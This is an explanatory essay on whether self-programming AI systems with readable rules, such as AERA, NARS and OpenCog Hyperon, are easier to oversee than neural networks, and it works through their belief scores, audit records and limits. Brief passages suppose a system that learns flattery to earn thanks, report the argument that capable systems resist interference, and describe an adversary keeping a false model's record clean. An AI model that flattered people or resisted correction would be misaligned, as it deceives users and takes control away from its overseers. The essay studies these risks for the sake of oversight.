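# Would AI systems that rewrite their own readable models be easier to oversee than neural networks?

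## What self-programming systems are and what oversight asks of them

A self-programming system is a program that creates, changes and deletes the rules, models or code that govern its own behaviour. Researchers have built such systems since the 1970s, mostly for small problems, hoping the systems could learn things their designers never anticipated. A neural network also changes as it learns, but its training adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, which nobody writes by hand or reads one by one.

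The difference matters for oversight, which is people's ability to find out what a system knows and pursues, predict what it will do, and correct or stop it. Several proponents of self-programming have argued that if a system keeps its knowledge as explicit rules, a person can simply read them. How far this argument holds depends on what the person wants to learn from the rules.

### One family tree, stored two ways

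*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described the training method that still underlies today's much larger neural networks. A network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each output from the units below it by the weight on that connection, adds up the results, and passes on a number that depends on the sum. The training program compares the network's output y with the desired output d. The total error is E = ½ Σ (y − d)², summed over all output units and all examples. A backward pass through the layers then calculates the slope ∂E/∂w for every weight w, which is how fast the error would grow if that weight increased slightly. The program moves each weight a small step against its slope, Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w, where ε sets the size of the step, and repeats the process.

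One of their test problems involved two invented families, one English and one Italian, with twelve people each and the same structure. The two trees yield 104 questions such as "who are Colin's aunts?" After training on 100 of them for 1,500 sweeps, the network answered the remaining four correctly.

The network in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) stores the fact that Colin has two aunts, Margaret and Jennifer. Going by its layer sizes, the network has 576 connections, and no single one holds this fact. Hinton pointed out that changing the weights to add knowledge about one concept also affects what the network has stored about similar concepts. He considered this an advantage because it makes the network generalise, but it is a drawback for someone who wants to remove one fact and leave the rest alone.

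Quinlan (1990), in *Learning Logical Definitions from Relations*, gave the same family data to FOIL, a program that learns logical clauses from examples. In his notation, two clauses are enough to give Colin his aunts (the wording here is only an illustration):

```
aunt(A, B) ← sister(A, C), father(C, B)
aunt(A, B) ← wife(A, D), brother(D, C), mother(C, B)
```

Jennifer is Colin's aunt because she is his father's sister, and Margaret is his aunt because she is married to his mother's brother. If someone deletes the lower clause, Margaret no longer qualifies as an aunt, but Jennifer still does. Gina, in the Italian family, also loses a niece and a nephew. Editing a rule can therefore change more than one fact, but a person can work out the complete list of losses by hand.

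FOIL answered 78 of 80 test questions correctly over twenty trials, against 7 of 8 for Hinton's network over two. These samples are too small and the problem too tidy to show which method learns better, but the results suggest that explicit rules don't reduce accuracy on a problem of this size.

### Where the idea came from

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget held that children build their understanding of the world by acting on it. In *Made-up minds*, an MIT doctoral thesis, Drescher (1989) turned this idea into a program called the schema mechanism. In the book that followed, *Made-Up Minds*, Drescher (1991) used the program to elaborate and test Piaget's theory.

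*A Constructivist Approach to Artificial Intelligence Reexamined* (Ramstad, 1993) gives the clearest short account of Drescher's program, which Ramstad rebuilt as a student from Drescher's descriptions. The program controls a simulated hand and eye in a world seven squares wide and seven deep. It starts with ten actions, about 140 on-off sensor readings and no information about how they relate. It learns schemas, each with a context, an action and a result. For example, it starts with an empty schema for grasping, /grasp/. It then finds from its statistics that the reading hgr (hand closed and holding something) comes on far more often after a grasp than after other actions, so it adds /grasp/hgr. Later it finds that this result follows more reliably when tactl is on, meaning that something touches the left edge of the hand, and it adds tactl/grasp/hgr. Ramstad wrote that a person can examine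 the finished schemas directly, while deriving rules from the final state of a neural network is difficult.

Even this small program can create "synthetic items", new on-off states that mark when an otherwise unreliable schema would succeed. One of them might represent "the object is in that spot, though out of view", but no designer named it, so a reader has to work out what it stands for.

Kristinn Thórisson, an AI researcher at Reykjavik University, argued in *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I* (2009) that hand-built AI systems would stall, partly because troublesome interactions between their modules grow exponentially with the size of the system. He called the hand-built approach constructionist. In the constructivist alternative, designers supply a seed, a small body of code, goals and knowledge, and the system grows the rest through experience. Thórisson repeated his criticism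 of the hand-built approach in *A New Constructivist AI* (2012), and Thórisson and Minsky still recommended a constructivist stance as a starting point for machines with general intelligence in *The Future of AI Research* (2022).

Thórisson asked for small "white-box" components so that the system could understand its own parts, since a program can hardly rebuild what it cannot analyse. Human oversight was at most a by-product. Parts simple enough for a machine to model may well be simple enough for a person to read, but that claim needs separate evidence.

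The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* devoted a special issue to the subject in 2012. Its editorial, by Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues (2012), in *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence*, defines self-programming as a process that takes a set of actions and a goal and produces a program, composed of those actions, that should reach the goal. Designers supply the principles, and experience settles the details. The editorial distinguishes three levels:

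- At level one, a system composes new programs from a fixed set of basic actions.
- At level two, it also creates new basic actions.
- At level three, it can change the principles by which it does either, and so replace parts of what its designers gave it.

Learning that only tunes the parameters of an existing program does not count as self-programming. The definition does not, however, require legibility. The editorial's list of approaches includes reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards, and genetic programming, which evolves programs by variation and selection. Either can produce something that nobody can follow. The argument about oversight therefore applies only to those self-programming systems that also have a readable store.

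Four families of such systems come up repeatedly in the debate. The constructivist family centres on Thórisson and Eric Nivel's AERA, which grows small executable causal models from a seed. In the logical family, Pei Wang's NARS reasons over explicit statements and is designed for always having too little knowledge and computing power, while OpenCog Hyperon keeps knowledge and programs together in one graph that the programs can rewrite. The heuristic family goes back to Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, a collection of rules of thumb, some of which altered others. The newest family consists of language-model agents that edit their own code, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025. People can read these agents' code but not the weights of the gradient-trained language model it calls.

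### Four tasks for an overseer

A readable store is most helpful for finding out what knowledge a system contains. A reviewer of the schema mechanism can pick out the most reliable schemas and read them, as Ramstad did with the help of an analysis program.

Finding out what a system pursues is harder. A schema describes what would happen if the system acted, but contains no instruction to act. Drescher's program alternated between seeking states of high value and experimenting. Ramstad's version picks its actions at random and does not represent value, yet it reproduced Drescher's results. Someone who read only the schemas could not tell what either program was pursuing, or whether it was pursuing anything. Constructivist designers try to solve this by making the goals explicit too. They write top-level goals, called drives, from which the system derives its other goals, and a reviewer can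 read both. But Thórisson and colleagues acknowledge that in NARS, and in Nivel's earlier system Ikon Flux, derived goals may become logically independent of the original ones. A reviewer would then have to read the derived goals as well as the drives.

The third task is to predict what a system will do after it changes. The store describes only the current system, so the reviewer also has to understand the process that writes the store. Each further level of self-programming makes the system more flexible but also, in the editorial's words, "less stable and more complicated to be analyzed". But according to the editorial, the chain of programs writing programs has to end somewhere, and the protected part that the system cannot rewrite gives the reviewer a fixed place to start.

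Correcting a readable model by deleting a bad rule can affect what the program is able to learn later. In the schema mechanism, once the program has derived tactl/grasp/hgr from /grasp/hgr, the parent schema ignores every trial in which tactl is on, because the more specific schema covers those cases. Suppose someone deletes the specific schema by hand and changes nothing else. On Ramstad's description, the program would go on discarding the evidence from which it could relearn that schema. That might be what the editor wanted, or it might be a fault that nobody notices for a long time. To know which, the editor has to understand how the program keeps track of evidence as well as what the rule says.

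### Readable and auditable

Knowledge is readable if a person can understand its individual pieces. A system is auditable if a reviewer can determine its relevant behaviour from its contents in the time available. A system can have readable knowledge without being auditable, although people often cite readability as evidence of auditability.

Quinlan had FOIL learn to recognise illegal positions in a chess endgame with two kings and a rook. From 100 examples it produced short clauses, one of which classifies a position as illegal whenever the rook and the black king are on the same line. Anyone can read such a clause, but reading the clauses one at a time would not have shown Quinlan how accurate they were. He measured that by running such clauses on 10,000 new positions, where they were about 92.5 per cent accurate on average.

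Reading a learned definition catches some errors. FOIL learned the concept of an arch from four objects, only two of them arches, and its definition required just one of the two uprights to support the lintel. A person reading the definition sees the gap at once, but a test set would miss it unless it included a structure whose lintel rests on only that upright.

A neural network can be auditable too, even when gradient descent sets every number in it. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a tiny network to detect whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical, and they could explain from its weights exactly why it worked. Inputs in mirror-image positions had weights of equal size and opposite sign, so a symmetrical pattern cancelled to zero. The weights on each side were in the ratio 1:2:4, so no other pattern could cancel.

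Size matters a lot in these examples, and constructivist systems are supposed to get large. Thórisson and colleagues expect a successful one to contain several hundred times more self-generated code than its designers supplied. Thórisson envisaged hundreds of thousands of components, each no bigger than a small function. Reading 200,000 of them at one minute each would take one person more than 3,300 hours, and the system would keep rewriting them in the meantime. Software can do part of the reading, but then the reviewer has to trust the software's selection.

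### The two positions

Thórisson made the optimistic case most directly in *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI*, an interview with Muehlhauser for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. He said AERA is based on "explicit deterministic logic, as opposed to largely impenetrable sub-symbolic networks". Programmers write the drives that guide how its knowledge grows, and he argued that its ability to model itself should make it more predictable than ordinary software. Unlike with a human mind, people can "open the hood and take a look inside". He expected the result to resemble an autonomous hammer more than a dictator, but stressed that the research was still under way. His case is strong because a reviewer who finds a false belief or an unwanted goal written in a rule knows what to change and where to check afterwards.

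Sceptics can grant that the pieces are legible and still think that oversight is hard for other reasons. A symbol's label may not match what the system uses it for, or there may be too many pieces to check. The difficulty may also lie in the process that writes the knowledge, or in the system's goals, which was roughly Muehlhauser's objection. Thórisson had suggested that people who fear superhuman AI imagine something like a deranged human running on brittle software. Muehlhauser thought they were more likely worried by arguments like those his institute had published, including the argument that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to acquire resources and resist interference. At the end of the interview, he asked whether Thórisson's points undercut that reasoning too, and Thórisson answered, "Yes, absolutely."

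That reply does not answer the objection. Being able to read the system's model would help people discover a dangerous goal, possibly in time to change it, which is valuable. But designers would still need to know which goal to write in the first place, and whether the system would let them rewrite it.

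## How AERA builds and discards its own causal models

AERA is the system Thórisson was defending in the interview, and how much a person could learn by inspecting it depends on what it stores. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013), a technical report from Reykjavik University, describes it at length. The name stands for Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, which means that the system's parts produce new parts, its behaviour comes from its own goals and knowledge, and it can examine its own operation.

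AERA consists of a memory and an executive. The executive is a fixed program that matches patterns, runs rules and decides what to compute next. The memory holds the system's knowledge and goals, and learning changes only the memory. Planning and learning both result from many small programs running side by side, rather than from separate modules, so a reader can't find "the plan" in any one place.

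### Facts, models and guards

The smallest piece of knowledge in AERA is a fact, which consists of a statement such as "entity 12 has blue value 128", a likelihood between 0 and 1, and the time interval, in microseconds, during which the system considers it true. A counter-fact records that the system did not observe something during an interval. Facts that overlap in time can form a composite state, such as a bus that is yellow, runs on line 19 and has a certain number plate. The likelihood of a composite state equals that of its least likely part.

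A causal model joins a left pattern to a right pattern and can run in either direction. In the seed of AERA's first test system, one model links the command to grab an object to the hand holding that object. Running it forwards from the command produces a prediction that the hand will hold the object, while running it backwards from the goal of holding the object produces a sub-goal of issuing the command. The output of one model can match a pattern in another, so models form chains, with the drives set by the designers at the top and commands to the machinery at the bottom.

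Drives describe states that no sensor can confirm, such as "keep operating successfully". The programmers therefore write a few top-level models in which an observable event, such as a reward from the owner, counts as success. A reviewer would want to read these models first, since every goal the system derives from a drive depends on them.

Guards are equations that compute the numbers in one pattern from those in the other. AERA uses only linear equations that it can also run backwards, and it approximates more complicated functions by applying linear ones repeatedly. A model can also predict that another model will succeed or fail when a certain condition holds. Nivel and colleagues call this a pre-condition. Before the executive lets a model run, it compares the likelihood of the strongest pre-condition in favour with that of the strongest one against.

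### How AERA divides its computing time

AERA never has time to run every model on every fact, so it ranks the possible jobs. The ranking starts from the reliability of each model:

reliability = e⁺ / (e + 1)

Here e is how many of the model's predictions the system has checked, and e⁺ is how many of those came true. The success rate is e⁺/e. Adding 1 to the denominator lowers reliability most for models with few checked predictions. A model that was right on its only trial has a success rate of 1 but a reliability of 0.5, while a model that was right 99 times out of 99 has a reliability of 0.99.

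The likelihood of a prediction is the product of the reliabilities of the models in the chain behind it. Three models at 0.9 each give 0.73, so long chains tend to give less likely predictions. AERA multiplies this likelihood by urgency, which grows as the deadline approaches, to get an expected value. The priority of a forward step is the expected value of its input times the utility of the model. A model has high utility for forward steps if it has produced valuable goals that are still open. For a backward step, utility depends on the model's predictions instead. Low-priority steps wait, and some never run.

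Before AERA acts on a sub-goal, it simulates the consequences. It drops the sub-goal if it predicts that pursuing it would cause a more valuable goal to fail, or that a better method will achieve the same result.

Thórisson described AERA's logic as explicit and deterministic, which seems fair for a single model. But Nivel and colleagues call the whole system "essentially non-deterministic", in the sense that its response to a situation depends on what it has learned since it last faced that situation. Which models run also depends on how busy the processor is. A reviewer with a complete printout of the models would still need to know the priorities at the moment of action to predict what AERA would do.

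### Learning from surprise

AERA learns when a goal comes true without any model having predicted it, or when a prediction fails without warning. For every goal and every prediction, the executive sets up a small program called a pattern extractor, which works in five steps:

1. It collects inputs until the deadline of the goal or prediction, giving preference to those that existing models treat as useful.
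2. At the deadline, it stops if some model foresaw the outcome.
3. Otherwise it discards the inputs that existing models or composite states have already used, and sorts the rest by time.
4. From each remaining input it builds a candidate model, with the input on the left and the surprising event on the right. It replaces particular values with variables and looks for guards that connect them.
5. If it can't account for a variable, it tries an older input as a pre-condition. It deletes any candidate whose deadline it can't compute, because nothing could then check the candidate's predictions.

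The extractor relies on the rule of thumb that "time precedence indicates causality". Nivel and colleagues admit that explaining an event this way is much closer to guessing than to proving. A newly made "causal model" is therefore a guess, and its label is not evidence that the system has found a cause.

AERA tests its models after building them. A monitor checks each prediction at its deadline and updates the reliability of the model that made it. If the reliability falls below a threshold, AERA phases the model out. A phased-out model keeps making predictions, but models in regular service don't act on them. It can recover and return to service, but if its reliability falls below a second, lower threshold, AERA deletes it. AERA bases these decisions on reliability calculated from a fixed number of trials, because reliability calculated from a long record changes slowly.

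A separate routine deletes the models that have gone unused the longest. It could plausibly remove a correct rule about a rare emergency just because the emergency had not happened lately.

A small invented example shows the loop at work. Suppose that AERA has the goal of a ball being at the 50 cm mark, and the ball gets there although no model predicted it. Three seconds earlier, the system recorded the ball at 20 cm, rolling at 10 cm per second. Two of the report's guard templates fit this observation:

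- Model A: new position = old position + speed × 3
- Model B: new position = old position + 30

The table assumes that the extractor proposes both models and that the thresholds are 0.30 for phasing out and 0.15 for deletion. It counts the first observation as one success for each model and ignores any pre-conditions that AERA might add.

| Start (cm) | Speed (cm/s) | Position after 3 s | A predicts | Reliability of A | B predicts | Reliability of B |
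|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 50 | – | 0.50 | – | 0.50 |
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 25 | 0.67 | 40 | 0.33 |
| 40 | 2 | 46 | 46 | 0.75 | 70 | 0.25 (phased out) |
| 5 | 20 | 65 | 65 | 0.80 | 35 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 4 | 42 | 42 | 0.83 | 60 | 0.17 |
| 15 | 6 | 33 | 33 | 0.86 | 45 | 0.14 (deleted) |

Model A also works backwards. If the ball is at 20 cm and the goal is for it to reach 80 cm in three seconds, the guard gives a speed of (80 − 20)/3 = 20 cm per second. That speed becomes a sub-goal for any model that links a push to a speed.

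Because the models are readable, someone who knows how balls roll can see at once that model B leaves out speed, whereas AERA needed five more trials to discard that model. The same reader would notice that model A leaves out friction and walls, and could predict where it will fail.

AERA's models become harder to read once it starts to narrow their scope. Nivel and colleagues describe a system that has to predict which bus goes to Reykjavik University. Its original model predicts that any bus will go there, whatever its colour, line and number plate. It then sees two yellow buses on line 19 that do, and yellow buses on lines 14 and 15 that don't. AERA leaves the original model unchanged and adds pre-conditions. One counts in favour of any yellow bus on line 19, another counts against yellow buses in general, and a further model stops the second from overruling the first. A person who read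 only the original model would conclude that AERA predicts every bus will go to the university. Nivel and colleagues expect the system to find a single, simpler model eventually, but until then its actual prediction depends on several models together.

### Small changes instead of proofs

A system that rewrites itself might damage itself. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, avoids this by changing itself only after proving that the change would better serve its original goal. Nivel and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, thought finding such proofs would probably be intractable. They argued that AERA "doesn't need shielding against destructive rewriting", because it only adds or removes very small parts.

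Adding a model is safe, on their account, because it very probably starts with lower reliability than established models, so it can't change much until evidence accumulates. Removing a model is safe because it has already led to bad results, and its failure prompts the system to propose several better candidates.

The argument about additions is convincing where a new model competes with an old one. In the ball example, the old one, with a reliability of 0.95, would easily outrank a new one at 0.50. But in an unfamiliar situation there may be no established model. AERA's rules allow it to commit to a sub-goal as long as it predicts no harm to its existing goals, so it could act on an almost untested model simply because it had nothing better.

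Reliability also measures only whether predictions come true. A system whose drive is to be thanked might learn that flattery earns thanks, and that model would have an excellent record. Small steps can therefore protect a system's competence without protecting what its designers intended. Nivel and colleagues exclude the management of drives from rewriting altogether, rather than relying on small steps to protect those intentions.

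They concede that the method fails if the system's inputs are inadequate, for instance because the environment is "too deceptive or adversarial". If every ball in AERA's experience had rolled at 10 cm per second, models A and B would have had identical records. Anyone who controlled what the system saw could keep a false model's record good for as long as they liked.

Their proposed remedy is curiosity, meaning the system would run its own experiments, such as pushing the ball at a different speed. The version they tested had no curiosity and learned only from surprises. It had difficulty with causes it could not observe directly.

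### What AERA records about its own operation

The executive automatically produces data about the system's own work. It records:

- every model that the system creates
- the success or failure of each goal and prediction
- the data that went into each composite state
- each run of a model, with the input and the resulting prediction
- regular measurements of the workload, including how far jobs overran their deadlines, what share of them the system cancelled, and the priorities below which it cancelled them.

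These records enter AERA's memory as facts, and it can learn from them as it learns from sensor data. It uses them to discover when one of its models tends to fail.

The record of model runs is probably the most useful one for a human reviewer. It could show which model produced a bad forecast and which input triggered that model. A reviewer who also had the system's goals and sub-goals might trace a command back to a drive. However, facts in AERA expire at the end of their time interval, so an audit would need a separate log that preserved them. Nivel and colleagues present the records as a way for the system to control itself, and their design does not include outside review.

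Under heavy load, AERA or a second AERA supervising it could use the workload data to raise the deletion thresholds, delete unused models or lower the priority of some drives. The designers also hoped the records would help AERA grow. Once a sequence of models had proved useful and reliable, the system could compile it into machine code, which runs faster but is more rigid. This would make the skills AERA uses most harder to read, unless it kept the original models alongside the compiled version.

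### Two experiments with interviews

The test system, S1, had to learn how to conduct an interview by watching two people do it. The two saw each other as avatars across a virtual table while sensors tracked their heads and arms and software transcribed their speech. S1 received all this as a stream of time-stamped data. Its seed contained a few commands (move the hand, grab, release, point), models of what these commands do, categories for the sensor data, and several top-level goals. One goal was "pleasing the interviewer", which the designers defined as the interviewer saying "thank you" or asking a new question.

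In the first experiment, the interviewer told the interviewee to move coloured cubes and spheres, using phrases such as "take the blue cube" and "put it there". S1 watched for about 2.5 minutes, or 17 turns of conversation. It then took each role in turn and, according to Nivel and colleagues, made no errors. It had learned that it could get the other person to move an object by asking, and that the word "there" goes with a pointing gesture.

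AERA had also learned to use "it" for the object that had most of its attention, as measured by job priority. Someone searching the models for a definition of "it" might not find a complete one, because part of the meaning came from the scheduler.

The second experiment was much harder. The conversation was about recycling, with objects such as a glass bottle, an aluminium can and a newspaper on the table. The vocabulary had 100 words, and S1 received no grammar. It observed for about 20 hours, or 8,000 turns, and again Nivel and colleagues found no errors afterwards. S1 put its words in the right order, answered questions, and pointed at or picked up the right objects while talking about them.

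In one variant, the interview had a time limit, and S1 had seen the human interviewer interrupt as the limit approached. When S1 was the interviewer, a person deliberately answered the first questions slowly, a situation S1 had not seen before. S1 predicted that the interview would overrun, and it interrupted.

S1 learned a lot from a small seed, but the evidence that it made no errors is limited. It watched two of its developers and was then tested in conversation with one of them. Nivel and colleagues expected its skills to carry over to a wider audience because the conversations were unscripted, but they did not test this in the experiments.

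The researchers looked for errors by watching the videos and also used t-pattern analysis, a statistical method that finds sequences of events recurring with similar timing. One pattern of 49 events appeared in the conversation between the two people and in both of S1's roles, and it covered 77 per cent of the combined time. This is good evidence that S1 had learned the rhythm of an interview, but much weaker evidence that the answers made sense. Whether they did was left to the judgement of the people watching.

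The test conversations lasted "tens of minutes each". At the pace of the observed interviews, half an hour would contain about 200 turns. Even if S1 made no errors in those turns, the usual statistical rule of thumb implies that its true error rate could have been as high as about 1.5 per cent.

Computer Weekly's *Icelandic researcher advocates for an overhaul of artificial intelligence* reports that S1 ran on an ordinary desktop computer, started from two pages of seed code and wrote over 100 pages of executable code. That is roughly a fiftyfold expansion, well short of the several hundredfold that Thórisson and colleagues expect from a successful constructivist system.

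A patient reviewer could read 100 pages, so S1 is a good candidate for a test of auditability, but in the experiments no outsider read the learned models and tried to predict what S1 would do. S1 also didn't use its own records to model and control itself, although the developers had already built that function. The experiments therefore show AERA writing its own knowledge but not managing its own operation.

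### AERA and its successors up to 2026

Work on AERA has continued at Reykjavik University and the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines. OpenAERA's project page, *Welcome to AERA*, still described the system as "under development" in June 2026. The system is now also called the Autonomous Empirical Reasoning Architecture. The European Union paid for the early work, and the technology company Cisco has supported the project since 2019. The developers call AERA the only implemented system for bounded recursive self-improvement, but that claim is hard to defend now that the Darwin Gödel Machine exists.

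OpenAERA's *Methodology* describes the system's knowledge as "compositional (transparent)" and says that the system learns causal models by performing experiments. Learning by experiment would partly fix S1's dependence on passive observation.

*Causal Generalization via Goal-Driven Analogy* (Sheikhlar and Thórisson, 2024) demonstrates the current version in detail. A simulated robot arm first learned to open its fingers slightly to grasp a small cube and wide to grasp a large one. It then had to pick up two spheres and a cylinder of familiar sizes but new shapes. The existing conditions for the wide grasp required a cube, so the standard planner could not apply them to a large sphere. The new mechanism compared the situation with those conditions. Three of the four facts matched, and the mechanism dropped the shape requirement but kept the size requirement.

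This experiment bears on the argument from small steps. Sheikhlar and Thórisson multiply the old model's confidence by the proportion of matching facts, here 0.75, so a generalised model never starts with more confidence than its parent. But AERA used the new conditions immediately, because it could not have grasped the sphere without them, though it checked the predicted result internally before moving the arm. Sheikhlar and Thórisson also define confidence as positive evidence divided by all evidence, without the extra 1 in the 2013 formula. Taken literally, this would give a model full confidence if its first trial succeeded, which removes the penalty for inexperience that the earlier safety argument relied on.

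The learned parts have labels such as mdl_514 and cst_513. A reader can still understand them from their contents, because the facts inside use ordinary terms for size and shape that the designers supplied.

The underlying doctoral thesis, Sheikhlar (2024), *Autonomous Causal Generalization*, tested the mechanism on several robot tasks and compared the extended AERA with NARS. The thesis committee praised the work but made the minor remark that the examples could have been "a bit more complex and diverse". The same criticism seems to apply to AERA's later demonstrations, since grasping a handful of simulated objects is a smaller task than S1's interview about recycling.

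Two members of the original AERA team, Bas Steunebrink and Eric Nivel, have also worked on a related design called Holon. *The Holon System* (Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel, 2022) defines general intelligence as "work on command". A machine assembling one product should be able to stop at once, accept a specification for another and start on it, using whatever it already knows. Like AERA, Holon revises its knowledge after a failed prediction or an unexpected success.

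AERA discards bad models through experience, whereas Holon is supposed to stay safe by reasoning in advance about whether a combination of parts keeps a required property, such as staying out of a forbidden area of a factory floor. This would improve oversight, because a reviewer could check the property without waiting for an accident. But the check would be only as reliable as the system's learned model of the factory.

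Steunebrink and colleagues say that a generally intelligent system needs to be "explainable and auditable", among other things. Their paper is an extended abstract and reports no experiments, so it gives no evidence on whether Holon is explainable or auditable in practice.

Published work on AERA has grown slowly in recent years. As of May 2026, the newest AERA papers listed in Thórisson's *Selected Publications & Presentations* were from 2024, and the newest entries in OpenAERA's *Publications* were from 2023. Some of the recent papers are about the explanations AERA generates for its own actions.

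On his staff page at Reykjavik University, Thórisson writes that he and his collaborators use AERA to study machine understanding, the teaching of artificial learners and the development of ethical values. He also lists "life-long scalability" among the features AERA demonstrates. In 2013, Nivel and colleagues wrote that their work was too recent to support a claim of scalability, and that they would need to build more prototypes first. The robot experiments of 2024 don't provide the missing evidence. S1's 100 pages of code, written after 20 hours of watching interviews, still appear to be the largest body of self-made knowledge for which the AERA team has given figures.

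## How NARS and OpenCog Hyperon store and revise what they know

AERA scores each causal model by how often its predictions come true. NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, keeps a similar score for every belief it stores, along with a list of the inputs the belief is based on. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, has worked on NARS since the 1980s. He designed it to work with knowledge that is always incomplete, so anything it learns from experience stays open to revision.

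### Two numbers for every belief

In Narsese, the notation NARS uses, a belief looks like this:

```
<robin --> bird>. {1.0 0.9}
```

The arrow means "is a kind of", and the full stop marks a belief. A question mark would turn it into a question and an exclamation mark into a goal. The first number is the frequency f and the second is the confidence c:

f = w⁺ / w

c = w / (w + k)

Here w is the amount of evidence and w⁺ is the part that supports the statement. Temple University's *NARS as an AGI* explains that confidence depends on how the evidence so far compares with a fixed amount of future evidence, k. The examples below use k = 1, so a confidence of 0.9 means nine units of evidence.

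Confidence measures how stable the frequency is, not the probability that the belief is true. If 9 out of 15 observations support a statement, one more observation can only move the frequency to 9/16 or 10/16. The gap between those values is 1/16, which equals 1 − c, where c is the confidence.

With k = 1, the product of the two numbers is w⁺/(w + 1), the same formula as AERA's reliability. *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (2024) notes that work on NARS also uses this product to estimate how reliable or useful a statement is. But the product doesn't show how much a rule has been tested. A rule that was right on its only trial and a rule that was right on 50 of 99 trials both have a reliability of 0.5. NARS would store the first as {1.0, 0.5} and the second as {0.51, 0.99}, so a reader can see that the first has barely been tested.

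### A worked revision

Suppose a delivery robot running NARS holds the belief "dogs are friendly" twice, once from its visits to a north park and once from a south park. To revise the belief, NARS adds up the evidence:

| Source | Friendly dogs | Dogs met | Frequency | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North park | 8 | 10 | 0.80 | 10/11 = 0.91 |
| South park | 1 | 5 | 0.20 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Combined | 9 | 15 | 0.60 | 15/16 = 0.94 |

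NARS doesn't need to store the evidence counts, because it can recover them from the confidence using w = kc/(1 − c), where w is the amount of evidence, c is the confidence and k is a constant. Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence* calls revision "a form of average". When NARS combines two bodies of evidence, the new frequency is closer to that of the larger body, and the new confidence is higher than either of the old ones.

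The confidence went up even though the evidence from the two parks conflicted sharply. Someone who read only the combined belief would conclude that dogs vary, while the two original beliefs suggest that something about the parks matters. NARS can keep the originals alongside the combined belief, but only while it has room in memory.

### The record of evidence

Adding the counts is only right if the two beliefs rest on separate evidence. If the five dogs in the second belief were among the ten in the first, the robot would be counting them twice. Wang (2013), in *Belief Revision in Probability Theory*, argued that a single probability for each statement can't reveal this problem, since very different evidence can produce the same probability. A system that revises its beliefs therefore has to store something about where they came from.

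NARS numbers its inputs and gives every belief a stamp, which lists the inputs the belief is based on. If two beliefs about the same statement share no inputs, NARS combines them. Otherwise, it keeps them separate and gives priority to the one with higher confidence.

*DriftScript* (Brady, 2026) gives an example from DriftNARS, a recent version of NARS. Brady entered "robins are birds" and "birds are animals", each with a frequency of 1.0 and a confidence of 0.9, and asked whether robins are animals. DriftNARS answered with a frequency of 1.0, a confidence of 0.81 and the stamp [2,1]. A reviewer can see that the answer rests on inputs 1 and 2 and can check the arithmetic, since 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If input 2 later turns out to be false, the reviewer can search for every belief with a 2 in its stamp.

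This makes a system easier to correct, but the stamp lists only the inputs behind a belief and leaves out the reasoning steps that led from them to the belief. NARS programs also cap the stamp's length, because a full record could grow forever, so the list may be incomplete for the beliefs with the longest history.

DriftNARS can also alert an outside program whenever it decides to act. The alert includes the rule behind the decision, the condition that triggered the rule, and the expectation, calculated as c × (f − 0.5) + 0.5. DriftNARS acts only if the expectation exceeds a threshold. An overseer who logged these alerts would have a stated reason for every action.

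Narsese is hard for newcomers, so Brady wrote DriftScript, which replaces most of its symbols with English keywords. Across 15 sample programs, the number of distinct symbols fell from 20 to 8, while the text became about 1.7 times as long. Brady didn't measure how well people understood the text. Twelve test programs produced identical output in both notations, so replacing symbols with keywords doesn't have to change how the system reasons.

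Designers can also make a belief impossible to revise. *A Defect in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2013) describes giving definitions and conventions infinite evidence, which no finite amount of experience can outweigh. A reviewer would want a list of these beliefs, because NARS will never correct mistakes in them.

### What NARS works on next

NARS groups its beliefs, questions and goals by concept and gives each concept and item a priority, which it uses to divide its computing time. In each cycle it picks a concept, then a task and a belief within that concept, and higher-priority ones are more likely to be picked. It applies whatever inference rules fit the pair and stores the results as new items. Priorities fade over time unless the concepts or items are used, and when a store is full, NARS drops the item with the lowest priority. It reports the best answer it has found so far and may replace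 it later.

The revision rule gives the same result whatever order the evidence arrives in. The robot counts 9 friendly dogs out of 15 whichever park it visits first. But the order affects which concepts are active when a new fact arrives, and therefore what NARS derives and forgets. So two robots that have the same experiences in a different order can end up with different beliefs.

The answer also depends on when the question is asked. Brady's robin script gives DriftNARS five cycles before the question and five more after it. A system that had not yet combined the two facts would have no answer, even though it already had all the evidence. A question is also a task that competes for computing time, so questioning a running system changes what it processes next, and it would be safer for an inspector to question a copy.

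*A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning* (Wang, 2021) treats learning and reasoning as aspects of a single process. NARS has no separate training phase, so a reviewer has no finished model to approve before the system is put to use. As with AERA, a reviewer would need to know the system's priorities as well as its beliefs to predict its behaviour, which would still depend partly on chance.

The demonstrations of NARS are small. In one of Brady's scripts, DriftNARS twice observed the sequence of seeing food, grabbing it and then having it. It formed the rule that grabbing visible food leads to having food, and used that rule the next time its goal was to have food. In another, it planned to pick up a key and then unlock a door, though Brady warns that longer plans may fail, depending on the number of cycles and the priorities. Earlier work used NARS outside the text console. The Lifeboat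 Foundation describes a mobile robot that picked up bottles using OpenNARS for Applications, the program from which DriftNARS descends.

### Hyperon's shared graph

OpenCog Hyperon is a framework for building AI systems that can rewrite themselves much more freely than NARS can. Ben Goertzel, who heads the AI organisation SingularityNET, leads the project. In *OpenCog Hyperon*, Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) describe it as a mostly new version of OpenCog, which dates from 2008.

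Hyperon stores facts, rules and programs together in a graph called the Atomspace. Links in this graph can connect other links as well as single items, so one expression can be about another. Developers write the expressions in a language called MeTTa, and a MeTTa program can add expressions to the store that contains the program itself. Here is an invented example:

```
(= (speed-limit) 10)
!(add-atom &self (= (speed-limit) 50))
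```

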